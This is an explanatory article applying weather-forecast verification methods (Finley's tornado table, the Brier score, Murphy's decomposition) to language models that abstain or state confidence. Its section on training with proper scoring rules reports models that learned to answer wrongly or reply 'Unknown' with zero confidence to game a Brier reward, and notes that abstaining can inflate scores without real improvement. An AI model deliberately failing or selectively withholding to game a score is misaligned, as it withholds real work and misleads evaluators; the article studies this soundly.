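# Evaluating AI systems that decline to answer, with tools from weather forecast verification

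## Forecast verification and AI systems that decline to answer

Forecast verification compares forecasts with what happened to judge how good the forecasts were. Meteorologists have worked on its methods since the 1880s, mostly for rain, temperature and storms, but little in them is specific to weather. They apply to any source that gives the probability of something before the outcome is known. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can be such a source when it answers a question and gives a probability that its answer is right. A grader then marks the answer right or wrong.

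Many of these systems can also reply "I don't know". Users often want that, since a confident wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. But it makes the systems harder to evaluate. A system that answers only easy questions will have an excellent record on the questions it answers, so an excellent record could reflect broad knowledge or just frequent declining. Weather forecasters faced a closely related problem in 1884.

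### Forecast–outcome pairs and three kinds of goodness

Forecast verification starts with a list of pairs, each consisting of a forecast, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and an outcome, rain or no rain. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, follow earlier work in studying the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which is how often each forecast occurs with each outcome. Apart from timing, this distribution contains all the information relevant to the quality of the forecasts. Any single score summarizes the distribution and loses some of that information.

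If f stands for the forecast and x for the outcome, the joint distribution splits into two factors:

$$p(f, x) = p(x \mid f)\, p(f)$$

The factor p(f) is how often the forecaster issues each forecast f, and p(x | f) is how often the event occurs after that forecast. For a language model, f is the stated confidence, and x is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A forecaster who starts declining difficult cases changes p(f) but may leave p(x | f) unchanged.

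An early example shows how much one can learn from the pairs without a score. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), a history of the field's beginnings, reports a comparison that the meteorologist Köppen made for Hamburg in the summer of 1883 between forecasts issued a month ahead and the weather that followed. The weather turned out cold after 50% of "warm" forecasts and 54% of "cold" forecasts, so the forecasts gave almost no information about which to expect. For daily forecasts, the figures were 8% and 95%.

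The standard account of what makes a forecast good is Murphy's (1993) *What is a good forecast?*, which distinguishes three kinds of goodness. One of these, consistency, is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. A forecaster who privately puts the chance of a storm at 40% but announces 70% to be on the safe side is inconsistent, whether or not the storm comes. Brooks and Doswell remark that consistency is the only kind entirely under the forecaster's control, and that other people have trouble checking it. For a language model, it is also unclear what the private belief would be.

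Most of verification deals with quality, the match between forecasts and outcomes. Forecasts can be good in one aspect of quality and poor in another. For example, it may rain on 70% of the days when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, while the forecasts still separate wet days from dry ones poorly.

A forecast's value is the benefit that people get from acting on it, and a forecast can have high quality but little value, or the reverse. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of meteorologists, gives examples of both. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but little value. A computer model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots would do poorly on most standard scores, yet it could be very useful to the person writing the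 public forecast.

Ben-Bouallègue (2026) writes in *What is a realistic forecast?* that Murphy's scheme is still a guiding reference, even as weather centres adopt models that learn from data instead of solving the equations of physics.

### Finley's tornadoes

In July 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day from March to May, Finley had declared conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States either favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Murphy's history pools the results:

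| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley calculated the share of correct forecasts as (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times out of 2,803, or 98.2%.

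The measure therefore ranked Finley below someone with no skill, even though he had some. His forecasts caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, while 100 tornado forecasts scattered at random would have caught about two. Gilbert objected that the percentage gives a correct "no tornado" the same credit as a correct "tornado", even though tornadoes are so rare that a correct "no tornado" takes almost no skill.

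Gilbert proposed leaving out the easy successes, the correct forecasts of no tornado. His first measure divides the 28 hits by all the occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or seen, 28 / (28 + 72 + 23), or 0.23. Subtracting the hits expected by chance from the numerator and denominator lowers this to 0.22. The philosopher C. S. Peirce instead took the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast and subtracted the share of occasions without a tornado on which he forecast one, which gives 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.52. All three measures give zero to a forecaster who always says "no tornado". The mathematician M. H. Doolittle, who had a measure of his own, later thanked Finley for a much-needed illustration of "the worthlessness of such computations". Köppen doubted that any single number could adequately measure the quality of forecasts, and the difference between 0.22 and 0.52 for the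 same table gives his doubt some support.

Finley issued a forecast for every district and every period. If he had been free to skip some and had withheld his 100 tornado forecasts, his percentage of correct forecasts would have risen to 2,680 / 2,703, or 99.1%. He would still have published 96% of his forecasts, but the missing 4% would have been the tornado forecasts people needed.

Gilbert's and Peirce's scores would have exposed that trick, since they give no credit to a forecaster with no hits. But some kinds of selection can still raise these scores. Murphy's month-by-month figures include 558 forecasts for eight-hour periods in May, about a fifth of the total. In that batch, 8 of the 10 tornado forecasts came true and 6 tornadoes occurred that had not been forecast. Gilbert's chance-corrected score for the batch is 0.49, more than double the score for the whole season. Finley could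 hardly have known in March that this batch would do best, but an AI system that attaches a confidence to each answer can use it to choose which answers to give before knowing whether they are correct.

H. H. Clayton, a participant in the debate, came near this point in 1891, when he listed what a fair rating of forecasts must take into account. For forecasts issued irregularly, he added the periods when the weather was settled and therefore easy to predict. Murphy notes that apparently nobody at the time asked whether a measure might change what a forecaster decides to forecast. G. W. Brier discussed this question in the 1950 paper that introduced what is now called the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes.

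### Abstention, coverage and selective accuracy

Researchers differ in how broadly they use the word "abstention." *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as refusing to answer a query, and includes refusals of requests that could cause harm. That definition is too broad for judging what a system knows. A system that declines to explain how to make a poison may be quite certain of the answer, but it follows a safety policy regardless of how likely it is to be right. For scoring knowledge, the relevant sense is narrower: a reply in which the system declines to answer because it is unsure.

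Refusals based on missing knowledge and refusals based on safety can be hard to tell apart from the reply. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses matched sets of prompts to study this problem. A system may refuse a request for someone's phone number because the person does not exist or because the person is real and the number is private, and the two refusals may read much alike. In the six models studied, both kinds of refusal shared a large part of the same internal signal, and the features specific to each kind emerged mainly in the later layers. A grader therefore has to look at the question as well as the wording of the reply.

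A second distinction is between questions that have no definite answer and questions whose answer the system may not have. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) mostly covers the first kind. In one example, an owner writes that a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and asks how much to give. Nobody can say without the dog's weight, so the correct reply is to decline or ask for the weight. Scoring gets difficult when a correct answer exists and the system might have produced it. Recognising an abstention also takes some judgement, because replies can hedge or answer in part. Kirichenko and colleagues used a language model to classify the replies, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled by hand.

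Two quantities describe what a system does with the option to abstain. Coverage is the share of all questions that it answers. Selective accuracy is the share of answered questions that it answers correctly. Multiplied together they give overall accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly:

$$\frac{\text{answered}}{\text{all}} \times \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{answered}} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{all}}$$

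*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the error rate among answered questions, which is one minus selective accuracy. It uses two imagined models to show that any one of these figures is of little use alone. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first looks far safer because it gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second. But the second looks far more knowledgeable because it answers 72% of all questions correctly, compared with 4.95% for the first. Neither comparison settles which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it kept only its most confident 5% of answers. A model can even lower its share of wrong answers by withholding answers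 at random, without getting any better at choosing when to abstain.

Published rankings give a rough idea of the size of the effect. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge and defined its own "hallucination rate" as how often a model guesses wrongly when it does not know the answer. On the leaderboard that the testing firm Artificial Analysis keeps for this test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, at 8%. In an earlier Artificial Analysis listing, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. A low rate is a merit, because a user would rather hear "I don't know" than an invented answer, but it is poor evidence that the model knows much.

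Brier's worry about forecasters who adapt to their scores also applies to language models, because developers train them directly on scores. One training method that Zhang and colleagues tested gives a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Like earlier researchers, they observed that models trained to abstain tend to settle into a narrow, cautious range of coverage, even when the developer changes the reward for abstaining.

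### A system with 100 questions

In a hypothetical example, a system receives 100 questions, each with a correct answer, and states one of three confidence levels for each question.

| Stated confidence | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% |
| 80% | 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| 60% | 20 | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 66 | 34 | 66% |

The system is right more often when it states higher confidence, but its stated confidence matches its accuracy only at 95%. When it states 80% it is right 60% of the time, and when it states 60% it is right 20% of the time. If its stated confidence were accurate at every level, it would have answered about 82 questions correctly, but it answered 66 correctly.

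Now let the same system abstain whenever its confidence falls below some cutoff. Nothing else about it changes.

| Policy | Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 66 | 34 | 66% | 66% |
| Answer at 80% or above | 80% | 62 | 18 | 77.5% | 62% |
| Answer at 95% only | 40% | 38 | 2 | 95% | 38% |

The strictest cutoff raises selective accuracy from 66% to 95% without improving the system itself. The record also no longer shows any overconfidence, because the system now abstains on every question where it was overconfident. Some of the improvement does reflect an ability to separate likely correct answers from likely errors, since withholding 60 answers at random would have left selective accuracy at about 66%.

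It is less clear whether the user is better off. The strictest cutoff removes 32 wrong answers and 28 correct ones. Most of the benefit comes from the 20 questions at 60% confidence, where abstaining removes 16 errors and only 4 correct answers, which many users would accept. On the 40 questions at 80% confidence, it removes 16 errors and 24 correct answers. Users would probably rather have those 40 answers if they can check one in a minute, but might not if they are about to act on one irreversibly.

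Overall accuracy has the opposite flaw from selective accuracy. It falls with each abstention that withholds a correct answer and never rises for one that prevents an error, so a system maximizing it should always guess. A better measure would credit an abstention only when it helps the user. It would also have to work with less information than the tables above contain. In an ordinary test of the most cautious version, the grader sees 40 marked answers and 60 abstentions, but cannot tell that 28 of the withheld answers would have been right.

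## Reliability and resolution in the Brier score

To see what abstentions do to a score, it helps to start with a system that answers every question and attaches a probability to each answer. The usual score for such probabilities is the Brier score. With f for the stated probability and x for the outcome (1 or 0), as before, its value over N cases is

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - x_i)^2$$

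Lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who says 50% every day scores 0.25 whatever the weather. (Brier's original formula added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so some papers report values twice as large.)

### Propriety

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q and states f. The expected score is

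$$\begin{aligned} q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2 &= f^2 - 2qf + q \\ &= (f-q)^2 + q(1-q) \end{aligned}$$

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on f, and (f − q)² is zero only when f = q. The inconsistent forecaster from the previous section, who believed 40% but announced 70%, would therefore expect a score of 0.33 instead of 0.24.

Some alternatives lack this property. If the score were the plain distance between f and x, without the square, its expected value would be q + f(1 − 2q), a straight line in f. A forecaster who believes the probability is 40% would then get the best expected score by announcing 0%. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, class counting how often the forecast fell on the right side of 50% as proper but not strictly proper, because no forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, but 51% and 99% score the same. The logarithmic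 score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is strictly proper like the Brier score, but it has no upper limit and becomes infinite if a single event forecast at 0% happens.

### Murphy's decomposition

The system from the previous section has a Brier score of 0.195 on its 100 questions. It could be overconfident, or it could just be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones, and the score alone does not show which. In 1973 Murphy split the score into parts that distinguish these two problems.

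Sort the cases into groups by stated probability. Group k has n_k cases, all with the stated probability f_k, and the event happened in a share x̄_k of them. Over all cases it happened in a share x̄, the base rate. Within one group the algebra above applies again, with x̄_k in place of q, so the group's average score is (f_k − x̄_k)² + x̄_k(1 − x̄_k). The last piece is the variance of the outcomes inside the group. Averaged over the groups, it equals the variance of all outcomes minus the variance between groups, and substituting that gives

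$$BS = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - \bar{x}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar{x}_k - \bar{x})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability here measures error, so smaller values are better. It is zero when the event happens on 70% of the occasions given a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast probability. Resolution is large when the event's frequency differs widely between groups of occasions given different forecasts. The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate and is largest, at 0.25, when the event happens half the time. Resolution cannot exceed the uncertainty term.

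For the running example, the contributions are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Share of questions | Share correct | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.03364 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.016 | 0.00144 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.032 | 0.04232 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.048 | 0.0774 |

The uncertainty term is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244, and 0.048 − 0.0774 + 0.2244 = 0.195, as it should be.

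Suppose someone uses this record to relabel the system's confidences, changing "80%" to 60% and "60%" to 20%. The reliability term drops to zero and the score to 0.147, without adding any information about the questions. Relabelling cannot improve resolution, because the same questions stay grouped together.

A forecaster who states 66% for every question, when the event happens 66% of the time, has perfect reliability. There is only one group of forecasts, so resolution is zero, and the score is 0.2244. These forecasts don't help anyone decide which answers to check, because every answer has the same number. A weather service that announced the long-term frequency of rain every morning would have the same problem.

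### Reliability diagrams and skill scores

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each group against the stated probability. Perfectly reliable forecasts lie on the diagonal. The running example has points at (0.95, 0.95), (0.80, 0.60) and (0.60, 0.20), so two of the three lie below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. The reliability term depends on the points' vertical distances to the diagonal. The resolution term depends on their vertical distances to a horizontal line at the base rate, so a flat curve means little resolution.

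To judge whether 0.195 is any good, forecasters compare it with the score of a reference forecast:

$$BSS = 1 - \frac{BS}{BS_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The second equality holds when the reference is the base rate of the same cases. This Brier skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than the reference, and negative for worse ones. The example system gets 0.13, and would get 0.34 with corrected confidences. A group of cases raises the skill score if its point is farther from the base-rate line than from the diagonal. The 60% group raises it, despite being the most overconfident, because its accuracy of 20% is farther from the base rate of 66% than from 60%. The 80% group lowers it because the system would have scored better on those 40 questions by stating 66%.

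The online guide by JWGFVR, the meteorologists' working group on forecast verification, warns that the Brier skill score is not strictly proper, that it is unstable in small samples, and that rarer events require more cases.

Two other measures are common in work on AI. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size, without squaring. The example system has an ECE of 0.16. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A coin flip scores 0.5, and the example system scores 0.83. ECE measures only calibration and AUROC only ranking, so neither can replace the other.

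### Bins and small samples

The system in the running example uses only three confidence levels. When a forecaster can state any value, such as 0.713, an evaluator has to group neighbouring values into bins, and the choice of bins changes the result. If the evaluator puts the example's 80% and 60% groups into one bin, resolution falls from 0.077 to 0.056, and the three terms add up to 0.211, although the Brier score is still 0.195. The difference comes from variation inside the bin, which the three terms leave out. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports such mismatches of 0.003 to 0.006 for language models' stated confidence, grouped into ten bins.

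Very fine bins are no better. If every case has its own bin, each observed frequency is 0 or 1, so resolution equals the uncertainty term and reliability equals the Brier score. The decomposition is then exact but uninformative.

Small samples inflate both terms. If a perfectly reliable forecaster spreads 100 forecasts evenly over ten bins, from 5% to 95%, the observed frequencies will differ slightly from the stated ones by chance, and the expected reliability term will be 0.017 instead of zero. With 1,000 forecasts it is 0.0017. A forecaster who assigns confidences at random over K bins has no real resolution, but for N forecasts the expected resolution term is (K − 1)/N times the uncertainty term. With ten bins, 100 questions and 66% accuracy, that is 0.020, about a quarter of what the example system achieves through real ability.

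Dimitriadis and colleagues illustrate the binning problem with 86 days of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, which produced drastically different reliability diagrams with nine, ten and eleven equal bins. Their remedy, CORP, derives the bins from the data under one assumption, that the event does not become less frequent as the stated probability rises. The procedure sorts the cases by stated probability and starts with each as its own group. Whenever a group has a lower event frequency than the group before it, the procedure merges the two, and it repeats this until the frequencies never fall from one group to the next. The remaining groups are the bins, and their event frequencies serve as recalibrated probabilities.

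The terms then come from comparing the scores of the original forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts and a constant forecast of the base rate, which are 0.195, 0.147 and 0.2244 in the running example. Miscalibration is 0.195 − 0.147 = 0.048 and discrimination is 0.2244 − 0.147 = 0.0774. These match Murphy's terms because the shares correct (20%, 60%, 95%) already rise with confidence. In general, the CORP terms are never negative, always combine exactly to give the original score, and work for any proper score.

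At Niamey, forecasts from the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which Dimitriadis and colleagues call world-leading, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate. Their discrimination, 0.044, was the second best of the four methods compared, but their miscalibration, 0.066, outweighed it. Statistical correction cut miscalibration to 0.018 but also reduced discrimination to 0.030.

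CORP fits the recalibration to the same outcomes that it scores, so chance still inflates both the reliability and resolution terms in small samples. It also adds a band around the diagonal that shows how far a truly reliable forecaster's curve would stray by chance. The band assumes that the cases are independent, and a benchmark with many near-identical questions would violate that assumption.

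### From rain to answers

All of this also applies to a language model if the event is "this answer is correct", but the base rate then depends on the model. Two forecasters working in the same city face the same base rate because they don't affect whether it rains. A language model produces the answers being scored, so its base rate is its own accuracy, and two models given the same questions can have different uncertainty terms.

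A system that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time gets a perfect Brier score of 0. The example system, which is right on 66 questions out of 100, scores 0.147 even with corrected confidences. When a system's accuracy improves from 20% to 50%, its uncertainty term rises from 0.16 to 0.25, and its Brier score may get worse. A Brier score for answers is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy.

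*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in real results. It gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and a probability for each. The questions ranged from multi-step calculations to the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A human volunteer took the same test, with internet access and one minute per question. The three best Brier scores were nearly identical but came with clearly different accuracies. In the table below, the last two columns are calculated from the first two.

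| | Accuracy | Brier score | Uncertainty term | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |

Compared with the volunteer's score, Gemini's depended more on accuracy and less on judging which answers were right. The skill score shows this difference but doesn't reflect Gemini's higher accuracy, so it cannot replace the accuracy column. It is undefined for the system that got no answers right, because the calculation is zero divided by zero.

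### Ways of obtaining a confidence

A weather forecaster issues a probability as part of the job, but the evaluator of a language model has to choose how to get one, and different methods give different probabilities for the same answer.

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. The model can state a percentage along with its answer, as in ConfidenceBench, or in a second turn after answering. This works with any model, including those that a company offers only as a service. But the model generates the percentage as text, just as it generates the answer, and the number may partly reflect how the question was worded.

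Another method uses the probabilities that the model computes while writing. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each with a probability, and an evaluator can average these over the answer. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found an AUROC of 0.80 when averaging over the tokens of the short answer alone, but only 0.64 when averaging over the whole reply. In a variant, the evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, offers two lettered options and reads the probability of each letter. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, averages over both orders of the options and does not treat the result as a probability of being correct until it has been recalibrated on questions with known answers.

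One can also ask the same question many times and use the share of replies that agree as a measure of confidence. This needs no access to the model's internals, but the computation grows with the number of replies, and a model that has learned a mistake thoroughly will repeat it every time. Researchers with access to the model's activations can instead train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from them whether the answer is right.

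Alves and Vermeersch compared several of these on one model with 2 billion parameters. Almost all the questions required the model to find an answer in a given passage, and it was right about 81% of the time.

| Source of confidence | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| Model judges its answer in a separate call | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 |
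| Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.134 |
| Trained probe | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 |
| Constant base rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

Stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, despite its excellent ECE. It took only 8 distinct values over 10,705 answers, and came close to a forecaster who always states the base rate. The probe's ECE was terrible, but relabelling its probabilities can repair that kind of error. Without its reliability error, the probe's Brier score would be about 0.09, while stated confidence would barely improve. However, the probe had the advantage of being trained on questions from the same sources.

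Results from other comparisons are more consistent for resolution than for reliability. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence and agreement between repeated replies had similar ECEs (0.036 and 0.043), but agreement had more than twice the resolution. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* also found low resolution in stated confidence, but with marked overconfidence, while its probe had almost no reliability error.

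Stated confidence can have substantial resolution. The ConfidenceBench figures imply that Claude Opus 4.6 had a resolution of at least 0.079, more than six times that of the 2-billion-parameter model. Part of that gap may come from the questions. ConfidenceBench mixes calculations that most models get right with facts that nobody could know, so a model can judge a good deal about its chances of being correct from the type of question alone.

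### How well calibrated recent models are

Results depend heavily on the model and the task. On ConfidenceBench, five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it answered 55% of the questions correctly.

Among newer models, three from Anthropic had low calibration errors in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026). The median expected calibration error (ECE) of their stated confidence across the annotation tasks was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Sonnet 5. The other 16 language models all had errors above 0.157. In question answering, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about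 82% of the time. Its stated confidence was nearly always between 90% and 100%, which leaves little room for resolution. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated and used a wider range of confidence levels.

Harder tasks can produce much larger errors. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, give each a probability, and then try to settle them all. Its stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, but it settled only 9 (10.3%) of the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, with proofs checked in the proof language Lean.

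The Brier score was 0.351. Grouping the results into five confidence bands gives a reliability term of 0.267, a resolution term of 0.010 and an uncertainty term of 0.093. Stating 10% for every conjecture would have scored 0.093, though nobody knew that rate beforehand.

The AUROC was 0.714, so the ranking seems to have carried some information. Of the 17 conjectures given at least 75%, 4 were solved, compared with 5 of the other 70. Resolution was only 0.010, against 0.077 in the running example, but with so few successes it could not have exceeded 0.093. Random confidences in five bands would also produce a resolution of about 0.004 on average in a sample this small, so the evidence for real resolution is weaker than the AUROC suggests. Khaitan and colleagues also note that some of the problems had similar proofs. And since the model kept only conjectures it rated at 50% or more, the study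 probably selected for conjectures whose chances the model had overestimated.

Some of the overconfidence seems to arise in training. Moon compared successive versions of four families of open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. The gap between the probability the models assigned to their chosen option and their accuracy was 9.3 percentage points larger after preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons of better and worse replies.

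### Training on proper scoring rules

A proper score rewards honest probabilities, so it can be used as the reward when training a model. This works fairly directly for forecasts of real-world events. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on about 7,000 questions from the news, such as whether a candidate would win an election. They repeated the training with five different proper scores and tested on 965 further questions.

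Training on each of the five rewards lowered the Brier score, from 0.186 for the untrained model to between 0.165 and 0.173. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.204. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score and the best ranking, and training on the logarithmic score gave the lowest ECE, 0.043 compared with 0.110 before training. The same forecaster is ideal under all five rewards, but the rewards move a model towards it differently over a limited number of training steps. The main comparison used one training run per reward, and when Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and logarithmic runs, the small differences in overall performance varied from run to run.

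The know-nothing problem becomes practical when the model itself answers the questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset. On easy mathematics problems it was 0.03%, while the same model trained only to be correct reached 95%. A model that honestly reports its chance q of being right expects a Brier score of q(1 − q), which it can reduce to zero by making sure its answer is wrong. Some models trained on rewards with this weakness ended up replying "Unknown" with confidence 0.

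The remedy is to add a point for a correct answer, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The expected reward for an honest model is then

$$q - q(1-q) = q^2$$

which rises with q, so the model gains from being right as well as from being honest about it. The balance matters. With twice the weight on the Brier score, the expected reward becomes q(2q − 1), which is negative whenever q is below one half, and deliberate failure pays on hard questions. Tan and colleagues observed that pattern on questions from which they had removed some of the evidence. Compared with training for correctness alone, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. With the original weight there was no such loss. The logarithmic score is riskier in this role because its penalty has no limit, and no fixed bonus for correct answers can outweigh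 it everywhere.

Damani and colleagues tested their combined reward on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Training for correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, about what a model gets by stating 100% every time. With the combined reward, accuracy was 62.1%, the Brier score 0.21, the AUROC 0.69 and the ECE 0.03. Most of the gain was in reliability, since stating 62% for every question would have scored about 0.235. A separate classifier trained to predict correctness did nearly as well, with a Brier score of 0.22. On six other datasets the gap was larger, with Brier scores of 0.21 for the combined reward and 0.27 for the classifier.

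Under this reward, an abstention with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0 if the grader marks "I don't know" as wrong. A guess with chance q of being right earns q² on average, which is never less than 0. A model trained this way should therefore always guess and express its doubt in the stated probability. Tan and colleagues leave open whether users want this when a question lacks the information needed to answer it, or whether the model should instead say with full confidence that the information is missing.

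## How withholding answers changes each part of the score

Suppose the system from the running example answers only the 40 questions on which it states 95% confidence, and an evaluator scores only those answers. Its Brier score falls from 0.195 to 0.0475, and Murphy's decomposition shows which parts of the score account for the change.

| Policy | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Skill score |
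|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.195 | 0.048 | 0.0774 | 0.2244 | 0.13 |
| Answer at 80% or above | 0.164 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.174 | 0.06 |
| Answer at 95% only | 0.0475 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0 |

The reliability term drops to zero because the system now withholds both overconfident groups; its confidences have not been corrected. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, warns that a model that answers only where it is confident will look better calibrated for that reason alone. This happens here, but the effect depends on which groups are overconfident. If the 95% group had been right only 80% of the time and the other groups had been well calibrated, the same withholding would have raised the reliability term from 0.009 to 0.0225.

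The uncertainty term drops to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 because the remaining questions are easier for this system. It got 34% of the full set wrong, but only 5% of the remaining questions. JWGFVR warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without real skill.

Resolution drops to zero because only one group remains. This worsens the Brier score by 0.0774, more than the 0.048 gained on reliability. The uncertainty term falls by 0.177, more than the Brier score's total improvement of 0.1475. The skill score falls to 0 because a constant forecast of 95% would do just as well on these 40 answers. The system itself is unchanged, so the Brier score improved and the skill score fell only because the sample is different.

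*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions against crediting a better Brier score to calibration alone. When the sets of questions differ, the uncertainty term can matter more than either calibration or resolution. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a probe on the open model Qwen3-14B had nearly the same Brier score on two sets of factual questions, 0.081 on TriviaQA and 0.076 on SimpleQA. Its resolution was 0.116 out of a possible 0.197 on TriviaQA, but only 0.004 on SimpleQA. The Brier score on SimpleQA was low mainly because the model got 93% of the answers wrong, so a probability near zero was nearly always about right.

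Withholding can also raise the uncertainty term if a system that starts well below 50% accuracy drops its worst answers. Ravikumar lists older SimpleQA results for eight models, which left between 0.9% and 75.3% of the questions unattempted. GPT-4o mini attempted 99.1% and got 8.7% of its attempts right, which gives an uncertainty term of 0.079. Claude 3 Haiku attempted 24.7% and got 20.6% of them right, which gives 0.164. Although Claude 3 Haiku was more accurate on what it attempted, its Brier score would be 0.085 worse if the other terms were equal. Ravikumar concludes that calibration figures are strictly comparable only at equal coverage. Even then, two systems may be answering different questions.

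Confidence values can also be missing by accident. On a third set of questions, about 28% of Qwen3-14B's replies contained no usable confidence. The expected calibration error was 0.436 on the remaining replies, and 0.410 on all replies when *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* counted each missing confidence as 0%. Filling in 0% can lower the error because 0% is the correct confidence for a wrong answer.

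### How well the system chooses what to answer

The ability to sort questions has vanished from the score, but the system still uses it when it decides which questions to answer. To measure it, an evaluator can score that decision over all 100 questions, treating "answered" and "withheld" as two groups. The answered questions are right 95% of the time. The withheld ones would have been right 28 times in 60, or 46.7%, which an evaluator can learn only by extra work, such as asking for the system's best guess. Overall accuracy is 66%, so the resolution of the split is

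$$0.4\,(0.95-0.66)^2 + 0.6\,(0.467-0.66)^2 = 0.056$$

With c for coverage, a for accuracy on the answered questions and w for accuracy on the withheld ones, this simplifies to

$$\text{resolution of the decision} = c\,(1-c)\,(a-w)^2$$

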